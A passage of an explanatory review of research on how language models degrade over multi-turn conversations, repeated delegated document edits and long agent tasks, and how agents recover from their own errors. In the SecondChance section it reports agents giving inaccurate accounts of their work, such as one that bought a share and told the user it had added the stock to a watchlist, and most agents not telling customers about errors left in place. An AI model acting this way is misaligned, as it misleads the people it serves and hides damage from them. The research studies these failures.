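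They also took 237 of the conversations that had gone worse and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. Some of these improvements could be due to chance, since each conversation had about six replacements. But on a subset with one model, Qwen3-14B, editing a reply helped more than running the conversation again. So a model's own words cause some of the failures, but probably not most of the drop.

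When someone tries to locate the reply that caused an error, the faulty step may be the model's reading of an earlier exchange, as *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) notes. The model could prevent some of these misreadings by asking questions first. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), current models recognize that information is missing, but they underestimate how much and stop asking too soon.

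A user's earlier words can also mislead a model. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight open models in conversations about services such as restaurant bookings, where users sometimes change a detail. After a change, simple classifiers could read both the old and the new value from the models' internal activity. This is expected, because later text can't alter how these models have already encoded earlier text. But the old value also affected the models' behavior. In conversations where a model had searched with an outdated value despite having the new one, the researchers hid the user's old message from it. This fixed 17 of 28 errors (61%) by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 (39%) by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while hiding unrelated text fixed only 7% to 11%.

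### Attempts at repair

More reasoning did not help in the original experiment. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%. Their replies were a third longer than those of the other models, which left more room for assumptions.

Reducing randomness helped only a little when the task arrived in pieces. At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always picks its most likely next word. This setting cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when it got the whole task at once. With one piece per message, unreliability was still 29.7, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Tiny differences in output remain at that setting, and one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation. Warning GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask about them, raised its average score by about one point.

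Repeating the request worked better. In one version, every message from the user also repeated all the earlier pieces. In another, the conversation ran as usual, and then a final message told the model that its answers had been wrong and restated everything. These are average scores on four of the tasks:

| Model | All pieces at once | One piece per message | Earlier pieces repeated each time | Everything restated at the end |
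|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

The last column is the best evidence that models fail to recover. The final message contains everything in the single-message control, plus a notice of the error, and the extra attempt can't lower the score. GPT-4o still scored 14 points below the control, and the main difference was the earlier conversation.

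Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to abandon such a conversation and start a new one. The user can ask the model to collect everything said so far, then paste the result into a fresh chat. The model gathers the information, but the user has to notice that the answer is wrong, decide that the conversation can't be repaired and check that the summary is complete. Noticing the errors is the hard part because nothing flags them to the user. In the experiment, only the marking program caught them.

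Software can take over some of this work. Dokme and Heck built a small controller that checks each database query before it runs. It uses the model's internal activity to identify which details the query should include, takes their values from the user's messages, and edits the query where it doesn't match. Across five models, the controller repaired 40.1% of the wrong queries and spoiled 3.5% of the right ones. Having the models write out everything the user currently wanted before each query repaired 21% to 25% of the wrong queries and spoiled about half of the right ones.

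The controller raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8% to 62.1%, but the share of conversations that achieved the user's goal rose only from 27.2% to 37.1%. Even with almost perfect queries, that share would have been only 42.3%, so many of the failures had other causes. The method also needs access to a model's internals and a fixed list of possible details, so it suits a booking service better than a general chatbot.

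### A user who never objects

The simulated user supplies the next fact and almost never says that the model has misunderstood. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat this as the main flaw. They argue that guessing early is rational for a model whose training rewards helpful answers and often penalizes evasive ones. A user who then continues without complaint seems to confirm the guess. They attribute the failure to the interaction rather than to the model's abilities.

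Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the assistant sees it. The mediator follows guidelines that another model writes by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. They report that this recovers a substantial part of the loss.

The objection to the passive user is fair, since a real Andrew might have said at once that he had baked no croissants. But Liu and colleagues also argue that better training or larger models alone can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to tell what the user wants. That may be true of real conversations, but not of this experiment, where the user has revealed every piece by the last message and the same pieces are enough when they arrive together. The mediator's success also suggests that the conversation contains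 enough information, since the mediator is itself a language model reading the same conversation.

Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test, and they expect real conversations to go worse, because real users also misunderstand things and get frustrated, and may never supply every detail. That is plausible, but real users can also object, which would help. Which effect is larger depends partly on how often users object, which researchers could measure in logs of real chats.

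The pieces are artificial too, since few people reveal a maths problem one fact at a time. In response, the team divided the same tasks into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight. They conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are two. It still seems to matter somewhat, although much of the increase in unreliability occurs with just two pieces. They also cite a study in which people who had to pass on complete questions through a chat gave all the details only 34% of the time.

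*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real threads of patients' medical questions instead of artificially splitting requests into pieces. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. But follow-ups are different questions and may be harder, and there is no way to tell whether that explains the drop without a single-message version for comparison.

### Requests that change, and newer models

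Users also correct themselves and change their minds. In a follow-up from Microsoft, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations in which the user adds a detail, corrects one, or switches to a related task that keeps some of the earlier details. They worked backwards from an existing test question, so that the last message always completes the original question and the original marking still applies. Only the final answer counts. These are GPT 5.5's scores:

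| Test | One message | Two details added | Two details corrected | Two switches of task | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80 | 76 | 77 | 65 | 71 |
| Search | 65 | 46 | 61 | 62 | 57 |
| Software repair | 86 | 80 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

The differences on the last test are unreliable, because it has only 50 tasks. Three other models, including GPT 5.1, scored zero on it after all six changes. The paper attributes this kind of collapse to agents using up their limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching the code, so these zeros are weak evidence of whether the models understood the request.

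GPT 5.1's maths score fell with more changes, but not with more messages alone. It scored 87.0 after three changes in four messages, 87.5 when three repeated messages extended the conversation to seven, and 82.0 after six changes in seven messages. Reasoning again made almost no difference.

Switching tasks hurt performance most on maths and database queries. When every message to GPT 5.5 included a correct restatement of the current request, its database score after two switches rose from 65 to 75, still short of 80. Some of that gain may come from removing real ambiguity. The automatic checks used the final request written out in full, so they don't show that a person reading the conversation would know which earlier details still applied.

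Fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning on such conversations also improved the model Qwen3-4B from 64% to 76% on changing requests, without making it worse on single messages. This is one small model on one kind of task, but it is some evidence that training can close the gap.

The drop in accuracy has shrunk since the first experiment, though it is hard to say by how much. Laban's team repeated the original test on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss fell from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than those figures suggest, because the article describes the new loss as measured against giving the model all the pieces in one message, and the original loss was about 36% on that measure.

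The follow-up results are more favourable. When details were added over the conversation, the condition closest to the original experiment, GPT 5.5 lost 3% on maths, where GPT-4.1 had lost 23%. GPT 5.5 lost 5% on database queries and 7% on software repair, but 29% on search. However, these conversations had only three messages, fewer than most of the original ones.

Two studies from September 2026 still find a drop. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations in which ten older and newer models answered factual questions that arrived one clue at a time. The loss was 17% when the models answered from memory and 11.7% when they could look up documents using all of the user's messages so far. For some of the search systems, much of that loss came from rewording the question as clues, before any conversation began. Repeating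 the earlier clues removed nearly all of the loss with certain search systems, but it never did so in the original experiment.

Li and colleagues found that the size of the drop varies widely between models and tasks, and that the models with the best single-message scores don't always hold up best in conversation. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, so nobody has yet shown whether those models still do worse when they receive the original 627 tasks in pieces.

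## Twenty delegated edits to the same document

When a conversation goes wrong, the user can open a new chat, but if the error is in a file that the model has edited, the new chat starts from the damaged file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage builds up when models edit a document 20 times and nobody checks the results. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

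### Editing a ledger and undoing the edit

Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 4,000 words) and five to ten editing tasks. One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. One task is to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. Others are to convert the amounts to euros or to rewrite the ledger in a different accounting format. The model also receives distractors, which are related files it doesn't need, such as the organization's reimbursement policy.

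Grading such edits would normally require an expert's solution for each one. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing every instruction with its inverse. For example, one session splits the ledger by category, and a fresh session merges the files back into one, in date order. If both sessions work perfectly, the result is the original ledger. Each pair of edits is one round trip, and a run consists of ten consecutive round trips, or 20 interactions, each starting from the files that the previous one left.

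The reconstruction score after *k* interactions is

RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*ₖ),

where *s* is the original document, *ŝ*ₖ is the document after *k* interactions, and sim is their similarity, from 0 to 100%. Each field has its own program for calculating it. The program extracts the content before comparing it, so that harmless changes of format don't count. In a recipe, for example, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score considerably. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that exactly a quarter of the document is wrong, although the paper describes its results in those terms.

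The method can't show which of the two sessions made an error. It can also reward a half-finished edit, because that is easier to undo than a complete one. GPT 5.4 reviewed more than 12,000 steps and found that models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 94% of them, but only part of it in 17% of steps. The scores may therefore be slightly too high.

### What survived

The team tested 19 models. These are the results for the best three and for GPT 4o, an older model. A severe error here is a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip.

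| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a severe error | Share of all losses from severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% | 96% |

The 19 models' final scores averaged about 50, and a high early score did not guarantee a high final one. GPT 5 fell from 91.5 after the first round trip to 48.3 at the end, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 91.1 to 64.1.

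In individual runs, the document comes through some round trips almost intact and then loses 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These sudden drops don't show in the averages, which fall smoothly. Better models make fewer of these severe errors, and make them later. Someone who spot-checks a few good edits therefore learns little about the next one.

The type of damage also affects whether a person would notice it. In the weakest models, 70% to 73% of the loss came from missing content, which at least makes the document shorter. In Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, missing content accounted for only 22% to 27% of the loss. The rest came from content that was still there but wrong, which is harder to notice because, for example, a ledger with a wrong amount looks just like a correct one.

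Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached this level in 11 of the 52 fields. Python programming was the only field in which most models did (17 of 19). Models generally did better on code and on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose. The researchers link this to training, because developers can automatically check answers in such fields and reward correct ones.

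Longer documents degraded more. In a test with five kinds of document, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 for those of about 10,000. Removing distractor files raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

### No checks and no user

None of the runs includes a step for catching errors. No user reads the ledger between edits, and no program compares it with the previous version. Some checks would be easy to add. Splitting a ledger by category should leave the number of entries and the total amount unchanged, so a short program could check both and report a lost receipt, though it would not catch an expense in the wrong category.

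A second experiment gave four of the models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, so they could have written such checks themselves. All four did worse with the tools than without them. GPT 5.4 ended at 68.3 instead of 71.5, and GPT 4.1 at 40.4 instead of 49.5. The models often wrote files out again rather than editing them with code, and they had to process two to five times as much text. The paper describes the harness as basic, so the result doesn't show how a well-designed one would perform.

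The team repeated this point in May 2026 in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They described the benchmark as a stress test and said that production systems can reduce the damage through verification loops and specialized tools. That is plausible, but the notes include no measurements, so it is unclear how much damage such systems would prevent.

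The scoring programs may also be a weakness. GPT 5.4's ratings of the documents' similarity agreed only moderately with the programs' scores (a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper attributes this to flaws in the model's ratings, but some of the disagreement could come from programs that misread an unusual format. The team did inspect low-scoring documents by hand and reports that they consistently contained real damage.

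By late 2026, none of the 19 models was among the strongest. Scores had been rising quickly, from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. Current models would probably do better, but nobody seems to have published a rerun that shows by how much.

### Whether the damage compounds

The paper describes the errors as "compounding". The damage clearly accumulates, but errors compound in a stronger sense if they make later errors more likely or more harmful. The document should then deteriorate faster and faster.

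The scores show the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after one round trip. If every round trip preserved the same share of what was left, the score after ten would be

0.968¹⁰ ≈ 72%.

The actual score was 80.9%. The gap is even larger for Claude 4.6 Opus (55% calculated, 73.1% actual) and GPT 5.4 (56% calculated, 71.5% actual). In runs extended to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 kept losing content, but its score fell only about 14 points over the last 80 interactions, compared with 27 over the first 20.

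Repetition probably explains part of the slowdown. Most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so the later round trips repeat earlier tasks. Gemini's score fell by about 3% per round trip over the first six and about 1% per round trip over the last four. Severe errors became rarer at the same point. Among runs with no previous severe error, about 6% had one in each early round trip, compared with about 2% in each later one.

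A separate experiment supports this explanation. GPT 5.4 ended at 87.1 when it repeated a single task ten times, but at 66.9 when it cycled through different tasks on the same documents. Some damage can happen only once. For example, if splitting the ledger by category loses every note without a category, repeating the split can't lose those notes again.

Differences between documents would also produce a slowdown. Suppose that three quarters of the documents lose nothing and the other quarter lose 12.8% in every round trip. The average score would be 96.8% after one round trip and about 81% after ten. These are almost exactly Gemini's results, even though each document's rate of loss stays constant. The published averages can't show how much of the slowdown comes from such differences and how much from repetition.

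Later round trips also undid a little of the damage. Gemini's losses add up to 22.2 points per run, but its final score was only 19.1 points below the maximum, which implies that it regained about three points. The paper doesn't discuss these gains. A model may sometimes have used the rest of the document to restore a detail, or an edit may have reversed an earlier error by chance.

There is some evidence of compounding in the stronger sense. In round trips that scored below 20%, the model could no longer carry out the instructions for about 8% of steps, because earlier errors had removed the content those instructions referred to. The harm from distractors also grew faster than the number of round trips. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 after ten, though the first figure is small enough to be mostly noise.

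The evidence on document length is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper concludes that length and number of interactions "compound multiplicatively", because each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. But if each round trip lowered the score by another 0.7 points, the total loss after ten would be 7 points, nearly twice the measured loss.

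### Errors in the model's own context

Every edit in DELEGATE-52 runs in a fresh session, so a model never sees a record of its earlier mistakes, which persist only in the file. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the model sees its earlier answers, and wrong ones make it less accurate.

The task is simple enough for small models. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets a word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−5), the correct replies are 12 and 7. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

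Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on, either because the conversation was longer or because it contained more errors.

To tell these apart, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect, so length alone did little harm. But their accuracy fell as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

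Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply did not show this effect. At turn 100, they were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. The researchers suggest that training rewarded these models for correct answers rather than likely text, and that earlier turns had less influence because the reasoning from them was no longer in the conversation. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176, at a required accuracy of 80%.

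Asking the models to check themselves worked less well. The researchers told them to verify the last total every turn and recalculate it from the beginning if necessary. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks used up the limited amount of text they could process, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 models with reasoning hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped a model without reasoning, because it then saw fewer of its own errors.

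The researchers reviewed failed agent runs from three other benchmarks and estimated that in 20% to 48% of the failures, the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, a pattern that resembles self-conditioning. Repeated mistakes can have other causes, so it is hard to say how common self-conditioning is in practical work.

A fresh session prevents self-conditioning, but it also removes information that a model could use to repair an error. In the adding task, the words and the dictionary stay in the conversation, so the model can recalculate its total. But if an earlier session lost a receipt from the ledger, a model that receives the ledger later has no copy of the receipt and usually no sign that it existed, so more reasoning can't recover it. The reasoning model o3 ended DELEGATE-52 at 48.2, slightly below GPT 4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers.

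### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person rather than the model.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that study, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. In a November 2026 study of the abilities that matter for AI research, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original study.

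Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of the original results. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The horizon *h* is then a half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

2^(−*t*/*h*).

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon, and that its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, and the measured one was 15.

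Ord took the constant failure rate as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that all have to succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. It is weak evidence of poor recovery, because an agent that repaired 80% of its errors at every stage would also fail at a constant rate, though a lower one.

The growth in horizons does show that unrecovered errors have become rarer. An agent with a half-life of one hour makes a fatal error about once every 1.4 hours of human working time, and an agent with a half-life of 27 hours makes one about every 39 hours. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ. Success rates, like first-pass accuracy, can't show whether agents make fewer errors or repair more of them. An agent could get the same improvement by making one error where it used to make 27, or by making as many as before but repairing 96% of them instead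 of none.

### Failure rates during a task

How the failure rate changes during a task might be more informative, since it should rise if errors compound. People's success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord suggested that this may be because people are better at correcting earlier failures, or simply because the data combine people of different ability.

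In February 2026 he changed his mind about the agents. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's analysis that fits the data with a more flexible curve,

exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*),

where *s* sets the time scale and *k* describes how the failure rate changes. It is constant if *k* = 1, falls during the task if *k* is smaller, and rises if *k* is larger. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, which would mean that both become less likely to fail the further they get.

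But the curve compares different tasks, and long tasks differ from short ones in more than length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that *k* can be below 1 whether the failure rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises. As with the documents in DELEGATE-52, if some tasks are much harder than others, the hard ones produce most of the early failures, and the average rate falls even if no single task gets easier along the way. METR's tasks seem to differ in this way. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

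Zhao also tested the effect of length directly by giving two open reasoning models short and long versions of the same task. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. So a longer task can be harder from the start, before the model has made any errors that could compound.

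Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed agent runs, which provide some direct evidence on timing. In the median run, the error that led to the failure appeared only 18% of the way through. This fits the idea that the beginning is the riskiest part, but the study looked for the earliest error that contributed to each failure, which biases the result towards early steps.

The shape of the curve matters most for work that needs high reliability. For an agent with a horizon of 27 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes, while the newer curve, with *k* = 0.6, gives less than a minute and a half. The kind of curve METR uses fits the data about as well as the newer one but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's tasks also largely involve software, and DELEGATE-52 found the least damage in Python, so a long horizon on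 METR's tasks is poor evidence that an agent can safely edit a ledger.

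## Agents restarted just after a mistake

Researchers can measure recovery separately from overall success by starting an agent just after something has gone wrong. The agent begins with the damage already done and a record of the steps that led to it, and the researchers observe what it does next.

### Starting from a failed attempt

Letta, a company that builds software for agents, published an early test of this kind in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). A weak model, gpt-4o-mini, first attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. Letta kept the failed attempts and had five other models take over, with the files as gpt-4o-mini had left them and a record of its commands.

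The five models averaged 26.3% on the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2% when they took over after a mistake. Their ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a clean start (34.8%) but came third in recovery, while GPT-5 came first in recovery after scoring only 20.2% from a clean start. *Recovery-Bench*, a workshop paper, concludes that resilience to what earlier mistakes leave behind is a distinct measure of an agent's performance.

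That may be right, but the recovery tasks are ones that gpt-4o-mini failed, so they are probably harder than average. Some of the drop, and perhaps some of the change in ranking, could come from the harder tasks rather than from the damage.

A second comparison is more convincing, because it varies only what the new agent is told about the failed attempt. Models did best when they got the damaged files and no history. They did worse with a summary of the earlier commands, and worst with the full record. The record seems to have misled them, although it could have helped them find the error.

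Recovery-Bench scores only whether the agent finishes the task. It doesn't show whether the agent undid a particular error or told anyone about it.

### Collecting errors that agents really made

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, restarted agents after one known error and scored the repair, the task and the disclosure separately. They didn't plant the errors. Ten open-weight models made them while attempting 487 tasks from three existing tests:

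- τ²-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer of a telecom company or a bank
- BFCL, in which the agent carries out a series of scripted requests through function calls
- AppWorld, in which the agent completes tasks across a person's everyday apps

The models made 4,568 usable attempts. A program replayed all of them, including the successful ones, and flagged 1,886 data changes that differed from the reference solution. A flagged change may still be a valid alternative, so an AI scan picked out the doubtful cases among those the team had selected, and each was then reviewed individually.

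The 129 checkpoints were chosen to balance the kinds of error and the sizes of the models that made them, without regard to how well any model later recovered. Of these, 38 come from τ²-bench, 37 from BFCL and 54 from AppWorld. Each restores the data and the conversation to their state just after the error.

Every checkpoint contains exactly one detected error that still needs repair, so the results show what agents do with an unrepaired error, but not how often they make errors or how many they repair in ordinary runs. A few checkpoints may not contain a real error, since the evidence for 102 of the 129 comes only from the program and the AI scan. The program checks only the data, so it would miss wrong information an agent gave a customer earlier in the conversation.

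### Errors with and without a way back

An agent that leaves an error in place may have had no way to fix it. Before testing any agent, Dokme and colleagues therefore labelled the fixability of each error:

| Label | Evidence | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Permitted actions, run from the checkpoint, fixed the error | 57 |
| Proven impossible | The test's own code shows that no available action can fix it | 15 |
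| Unknown | Neither of these | 57 |

One of the impossible cases began when a user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no function for this at that point, so it bought one share and told the user the stock was on the watchlist. The trading system can mark an order as cancelled but can't delete it, so the order book can never return to its earlier state. Requiring a return to that state is a strict standard, since the user might well be satisfied with a cancelled order.

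The team also followed 30 of the BFCL attempts step by step to see when a fix stopped being possible. In nine, the error itself made a fix impossible, so only prevention would have helped. In 14, a fix was still possible at the end, and in the other seven the answer is unknown.

Rewinding the agent is not a general solution either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

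### A roaming mistake and four levels of help

A typical error in *τ²-Bench* (2025) involves a customer record that lists three phone lines under the same name. If the agent enables roaming on the wrong line, the system returns a success message, just as the shop's database did after the agent overwrote a stranger's address.

SecondChance restores the conversation at that point and lets a model continue with one of four levels of help:

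1. **Unaided:** the model gets only the ordinary history.
2. **Notified:** a note adds that "an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake".
3. **Localized:** the note also names the action, such as the call that enabled roaming in message 50.
4. **Plan-assisted:** the model also learns what the action changed, how to undo it if a verified way exists, and when to involve the customer.

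The notice indicates that a mistake occurred, the location identifies where, and the plan describes how to correct it. The model still has to carry out the correction and finish the task. The plan contains no invented customer consent and no values that appear only in the reference solution.

The scoring distinguishes three outcomes:

- **Correction** means that the specific damage is gone at the end of the run. In the roaming case, roaming is off again on the wrong line.
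- **State repair** means correction with all protected data intact.
- **Complete recovery** means state repair and success on the original task. If there is a customer, the agent must also achieve what the customer asked for, follow company policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error.

Applied to the roaming mistake, the rules would give these results:

| What the agent does next | Result |
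|---|---|
| Enables roaming on the right line but leaves it on for the wrong one | No correction, though the original test may still count the task as a success |
| Switches the wrong line off, tells the customer, then hands over to a human colleague with the request unfinished | Correction only |
| Puts both lines right but never mentions the mistake | Rejected |
| Puts both lines right and tells the customer, before or after the fix | Complete recovery |

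The agent doesn't have to ask before fixing the error. In the paper's worked example, GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, took 14 model calls to fix and report the error when it had the error's location. When it had a plan, it asked the customer first and took 18 calls.

### How often agents recovered

Dokme and colleagues ran 12 models, each with all four levels of help, for a total of 5,760 continuations. These are the percentages for five of the models and for all 12 together:

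| Model | Complete recovery, unaided | Notified | Localized | With a plan | Correction with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 16 | 15 | 16 | 27 | 43 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| All 12 models | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The two GPT models didn't run on AppWorld, so their figures aren't fully comparable with those of the other models.

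Telling agents that there was an error, or which action was wrong, made almost no difference for most models. Out of 1,437 runs at each level of help, agents corrected the error in 28 runs with no help, 33 when told there was an error, 33 when told where it was, and 151 when given a plan. Failure to notice the error therefore can't be the whole problem, because most models didn't correct it even when told the exact action.

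The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, whose correction rate on τ²-bench rose with every level of help, from 24% to 29%, 37% and 42%. Without a plan, the other 11 models corrected no τ²-bench errors.

The overall rates understate how well the models recover, because they include errors with no demonstrated fix. Only 37 of the 75 checkpoints that GPT-6.1-sol ran on have one. On those 37, it corrected 43% of the errors without a plan and 81% with a plan, and its rate of complete recovery rose from 32% to 54%. Most of the other models still did badly on these checkpoints, and six of the 12 completed fewer than 10% of the recoveries even with a plan. Twelve of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix were not corrected by any model in any of the three tests.

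Some models may simply be unable to do the task, with or without an error. To check this, the team ran ten open-weight models on 18 BFCL checkpoints, which gives 180 runs for each starting point:

| Starting point | Error corrected at the end | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the task, no error | – | 64 |
| After the error, unaided | 4 | 3 |
| After the error, with a plan | 48 | 27 |
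| After the error, with the exact corrective calls written out | 74 | 33 |
| After the harness has corrected the error | 163 | 83 |

The models completed only 64 of the 180 tasks from a clean start, so lack of ability explains many of the failures. But after the error they completed only three unaided, compared with 83 when the harness had corrected it first. BFCL compares the data with the reference solution, so an uncorrected error usually fails the task. Even when given the exact calls for the solution, the models left the error uncorrected in more than half of the runs.

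Most models in the main study continued a conversation that another model had produced. GPT-6.1-sol always did, since all the errors came from the ten open-weight models. Those errors may have been easier for it to detect than its own, or it may have relied on a history that it would not have produced itself. Several models, including GPT-6.1-sol, also ran with reasoning off or set low, although in the adding task reasoning helped models recover from earlier errors. The hosted models all came from OpenAI, and GPT-6.1-sol was the only strong recent model among the 12, so the low averages mostly describe smaller or older models.

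### Finished tasks that leave the damage behind

In AppWorld, 84 continuations passed the original test, but 40 of them left the error in place. Some of those 40 ended with a duplicate payment still there. First-pass accuracy would count all 40 as successes.

GPT-5.5, which was tested only in a smaller comparison, had the same problem to a greater degree. The team ran it three times on each of the 18 τ²-bench checkpoints with a demonstrated fix. Without help, it completed the task in 36 of 54 runs but corrected the error in none. When told where the error was, it completed the task in 34 runs and corrected the error in one. When given a repair plan, it corrected the error in 29 runs, so it could fix many of these errors but rarely did without instructions for the repair.

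Llama-3.3-70B failed in the opposite way. With a plan, it corrected ten of the 38 τ²-bench errors but never achieved what the customer wanted. Across all models, 72 BFCL runs with a plan corrected the error, but 35 of these left the task unfinished. In AppWorld, four of 25 corrections came with damage to other data.

Some agents also kept working on the wrong record. On the τ²-bench checkpoints with a demonstrated fix, gpt-oss-20b made further changes to the wrong record in 26% of its plan-assisted runs without correcting the error. In the roaming cases, for example, it might enable roaming on the wrong line again or buy extra data for that line. The researchers didn't judge whether these further changes were also errors.

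### Telling the customer

Most agents did not mention the error unless a plan prompted them to. On the 18 τ²-bench checkpoints with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan (including those with a notice or a location). No other model in the main study did so in more than 6% of such runs, although two thirds of them began with a note that something had gone wrong.

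With a plan, six models told the customer about the error in more than 60% of their runs, but they didn't always correct it. gpt-oss-20b disclosed the error in 61% of these runs and corrected it in none, while Qwen3-4B disclosed it in 67% and corrected it in 17%. A customer who is told about an uncorrected error knows about the problem but still has to get someone to fix it.

A language model judged whether each agent had disclosed the error and had to quote any disclosure it found. No person checked these judgments. A few wrong judgments could not explain the gap between 74% and 6%, but the 18 checkpoints come from only 14 telecom tasks, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

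The researchers added the disclosure requirement, which isn't in τ²-bench's company policies. It makes sense for roaming, because the customer may otherwise find an unexplained charge on the bill. The requirement had little effect on the number of complete recoveries. The final review covered 279 runs in which the agent had corrected the error. It rejected six for any reason and left 17 undecided because the record was unclear about whether the agent had told the customer.

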